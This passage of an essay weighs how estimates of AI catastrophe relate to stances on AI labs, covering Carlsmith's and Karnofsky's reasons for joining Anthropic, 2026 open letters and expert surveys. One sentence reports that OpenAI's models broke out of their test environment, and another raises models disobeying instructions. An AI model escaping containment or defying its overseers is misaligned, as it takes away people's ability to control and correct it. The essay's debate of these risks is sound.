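The argument depends heavily on the word "probably". Suppose current methods have a 10% chance of being able to work, Anthropic would certainly apply them well, and a rival would have a 90% chance of copying them in time. Anthropic's lead then adds one percentage point to the chance of success. If the likely rival is a company with much weaker safety practices and only a 50% chance of copying them in time, the lead adds five points. If the methods also have a 50% chance of being able to work, it adds 25. The argument also leaves out cases where the methods work only for a developer that applies them patiently, which are the cases Anthropic's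 supporters have in mind.

### Two people who joined Anthropic

Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team investigating how dangerous AI might be. When he left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, he published a long explanation, much of which could have come from an opponent of the company. He wrote that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence at a level of risk that a prudent civilisation would accept. The most promising plan he knows is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger, and that the only defensible reason for a company to build such a system is that someone else would build it anyway.

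He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier company can study alarming behaviour in the newest models, set an example for the industry, and warn governments with unusual credibility. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that they outweigh its contribution to racing. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but he concedes that this comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else.

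But his decision doesn't depend on that judgment. He starts by presuming that an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, good or bad, then argues that a particular job can have the opposite effect. He knows people doing valuable safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. So p and the gap between developers may determine whether someone should want Anthropic to lead, but not whether they should work there, which depends on how much the job itself would change p.

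Carlsmith raises a serious objection to his own job, which is that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions achieves little. He gives this some weight but still thinks the work is worth trying. One reader observed that many Anthropic employees seem to share his beliefs, yet the company's lobbying doesn't appear to follow from them. Carlsmith distrusts any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He thinks it should perhaps drop out of the AI race at some point, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

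Karnofsky's case rests on what other companies would do. Many critics see the AI race as a coordination problem, in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first, so anyone who joins is part of the problem. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this is a poor description of AI, because too many of the people involved don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If Anthropic withdrew, those people would be delighted and would recruit more easily. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly. He also said that if everyone thought as he does, they would probably pause development until a company could make a strong safety case.

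His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the leaders of other labs might be more frightened than they admit. Karnofsky didn't think so, and said he would have "egg on my face" if everyone secretly wished to slow down. In a later forum debate, one user gave a different reply that doesn't depend on secret fear, and pointed out that going from three companies in the race to two makes each 1.5 times as likely to win, so each has more to gain from its own safety work. The user also noted that two companies can reach an agreement more easily than three.

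Events in 2026 have weakened Karnofsky's premise. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that on 28 July employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking Washington for tools to pace AI. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The Axios headline describes the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, a description Karnofsky rejects.

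None of this proves him wrong, because asking for the means to slow down doesn't commit anyone to using them, and the signatures come from individual employees. But a coordination problem consists of people who would slow down if others did, and there are evidently more of them at the top of the industry than he supposed. Someone who put p at 50% in both years could reasonably have favoured joining Anthropic in 2025 and campaigning for an agreement in 2026. Some estimates also changed. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement had noticeably increased his hope of survival.

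Karnofsky also values a careful company for reasons that have little to do with its finishing first. He suggests that of every ten talented people who care most about safety, eight or nine should join the most responsible company they can find and one or two should join a less responsible one. A few people inside a careless lab might get it to adopt easy precautions. But if most safety-focused people joined careless labs, companies would lose the recruiting advantage that now rewards them for being careful.

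He said he would want no further part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs that it meant to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether the world would take the warning seriously or laugh and carry on. His decision would then depend more on how other people were likely to react than on any threshold of risk.

### When alignment looks easy

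One forum user is optimistic because they think deep learning, the method behind today's models, makes systems short-sighted. They argue that a system trained on a goal tends to pursue it in the obvious way and doesn't scheme for power in the distant future. They also consider language models a good place to start because these models understand ordinary instructions. The user who wanted a 150-year halt thinks deep learning is particularly hard to align, partly on Yudkowsky's authority. The two disagree about the technology that every frontier developer uses, which helps to explain why people at either extreme see little difference between developers on alignment.

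LeCun is optimistic for different reasons. He doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level AI, and he expects people to design later systems with controllable objectives. He worries more about a handful of companies controlling the technology, so he favours models that anyone can download and modify. Someone with his views might well rank Anthropic below a more careless company that publishes its models.

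Developers disagree about downloadable models. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a summer 2026 statement that invoked the open-source tradition. It published its own position, in which Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better models than America's. He added that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on downloadable models. These disagreements are about misuse and power, and would remain even if alignment were certain to succeed.

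They could also matter more than the alignment gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about the ten largest economies, eight of which are now democracies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight will have become authoritarian by 2040. A developer whose conduct reduced that chance by a tenth would lower it by 2.5 percentage points, about four times what the careful developer adds to the chance of alignment success when p is 99%. Authoritarian government is less bad than extinction because people can recover from it. Still, an optimist could reasonably choose between developers on these grounds.

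The speed of benefits also matters. With p at 99%, the careful developer's 0.6-point advantage would save about 47 million of the people now alive. If a successful AI would prevent all deaths, a nine-month delay would cancel that gain. With p at 50%, the delay would have to last 27 years to cancel the gain. An optimist who wants cures soon may therefore prefer the faster developer, while someone who puts p near 50% should accept almost any delay that one company could cause.

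A person's low estimate of doom can also depend on precautions that the person seems to reject. One participant in a discussion of OpenAI thinks catastrophe is unlikely and opposes a pause or a ban, but stressed that this estimate already takes into account humanity's response to the danger. The participant may be relying on regulation, safety research and public alarm to keep p high, so it would be a mistake to cite the estimate as a reason to do without them.

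### What surveys have measured

A forum user suspected that P(doom) matters far more to people in AI safety than to policymakers. To test this, the user considered paying for a poll asking American national security officials what chance of human extinction would lead them to support various measures. Another user liked the idea but warned that it would be hard to get officials to answer.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) have since done something close to this in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveying 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the government. About a quarter thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI,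 35% said less than 1%, 26% said 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people gave a figure for both the risk and the limit. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as 61% at or above their own limit, but the 16% whose answers fell in the same range could be above or below it. About 25 of the 111 clearly put the risk above their limit.

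The survey shows why an estimate alone can't predict a stance. Someone who puts the risk at 2% but would accept only a risk below 1% has reason to object to the whole enterprise, while someone who puts it at 10% and would accept 20% doesn't. As a group, the respondents preferred caution to speed, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues didn't calculate whether this preference was stronger among those with higher risk estimates. Their sample came from professional networks and referrals, so it may overrepresent people who already worried about AI.

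A February 2026 survey covered 59 people with much stronger views, all leaders and thinkers invited to a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 14% to 50%. Yet on average they leaned slightly towards giving work on misaligned AI a smaller share of the field's resources. They favoured a much larger share for work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, with 43 of the 59 wanting an increase. Only 15% named technical safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more money or effort.

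This is consistent with the group's high estimates of the risk, because the question was about extra resources, and a person can consider misalignment the greatest danger and still think another is more neglected. The published results don't relate people's risk estimates to their priorities. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation of −0.25 is weak enough to be chance in a group of 59. Those who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while the rest leaned towards spending less, so beliefs about timing may influence priorities at least as much as beliefs about risk do.

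One critic complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their agreement with certain ideas and had given them memos promoting the power-seizure agenda. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. If the critic is even partly right, the survey may have measured how ideas spread through a community, and that spread would also produce a link between estimates and stances.

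The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask its experts which policies they favour, but it did find that their estimates of catastrophe depend on how fast AI progresses. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. An expert with both estimates could sound fairly alarmed or fairly relaxed, depending on which one they quoted.

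Many people hold a stance with no estimate behind it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that American voters prefer required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban, which they can do without estimating P(doom). Most AI researchers also seem to spend little time on such estimates. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed the concerns of nearly 4,000 researchers and found that most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic risk. This doesn't mean they put the probability of alignment success near 100%, since some may not expect very capable AI or may never have thought about it.

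### Why the same estimate leads to different stances

A person who puts the risk at 10% may want a moratorium, even though a 90% chance of success is near the flat part of the curve. Suppose a ten-year halt would cut the risk of everyone's death from 10% to 2%. It would save 640 million lives in expectation, slightly more than the 620 million people who would die during the wait. If aligned AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the expected gain and loss are nearly equal, so the decision depends on other considerations. Someone who counts future generations will favour the halt, as will someone who thinks nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent.

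Carlsmith holds a version of this last belief, in that he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, whatever its intentions. One public statement, which several employees of the leading labs have signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Better alignment research could satisfy the first condition, but even p = 1 would not satisfy the second. Carlsmith hadn't signed the statement when a reader asked him about it, mostly because he wanted to think through how much public support an otherwise safe technology should need.

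People with the same estimate can also take different stances because they have different beliefs about government. A participant in a discussion of Yudkowsky's institute pointed out that someone with a high P(doom) might still oppose state control of AI because they expect officials to make things worse, while someone with a low one might support it because it could end the race. In the halt calculation, they disagree about s, the chance that things go well afterwards, which p does not measure.

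People's stance also depends on which companies they trust. One forum user thought extinction would not become less likely if OpenAI took over Anthropic, because they trusted Anthropic's leaders more and the race would continue anyway. They thought it would become less likely if Google's parent company, Alphabet, took over both, because there would be less racing, better security and less commercial pressure to hurry. On this view, the best leader is a company with little need to win, even though Anthropic outranks Google DeepMind in published safety grades. The user reached these conclusions without giving a P(doom).

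Financial interest could push people the same way, and both of Anthropic's recruits acknowledge it. Karnofsky is married to the company's president, and well before the company went public, Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry legitimate and said that people shouldn't simply trust him. A reader told Carlsmith that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if it is found unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict is real but decided to accept shares for the time being, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own security and freedom.

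Another Anthropic employee said that he barely thought about the value of his shares when he argued for costly safety measures. A critic answered that people often don't notice what influences them. A biased employee needn't lower their P(doom) to justify the job. They can keep it in double digits, as Carlsmith does, and instead overestimate how much safer their company is or underestimate how much it speeds up the race. Estimates of these two effects are harder to check than p, and hardly anyone publishes them.

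People may also adopt an estimate because it suits a stance they already hold. Several participants in the discussion of Carlsmith's move thought that spending every day among colleagues with the same belief could distort judgment more than owning shares in the company, and one of them added that this applies to pessimists too. A one-time survey can't distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic's staff mostly gave middling estimates, it might be because people with such estimates apply to work there, or because staff drift towards them after joining. It would help to survey the same people repeatedly, starting before they take the job. Carlsmith set out many of his views before he joined, so readers will be able to see whether they change, though a change could come from what he learns at the company as easily as from pressure to agree with his colleagues.
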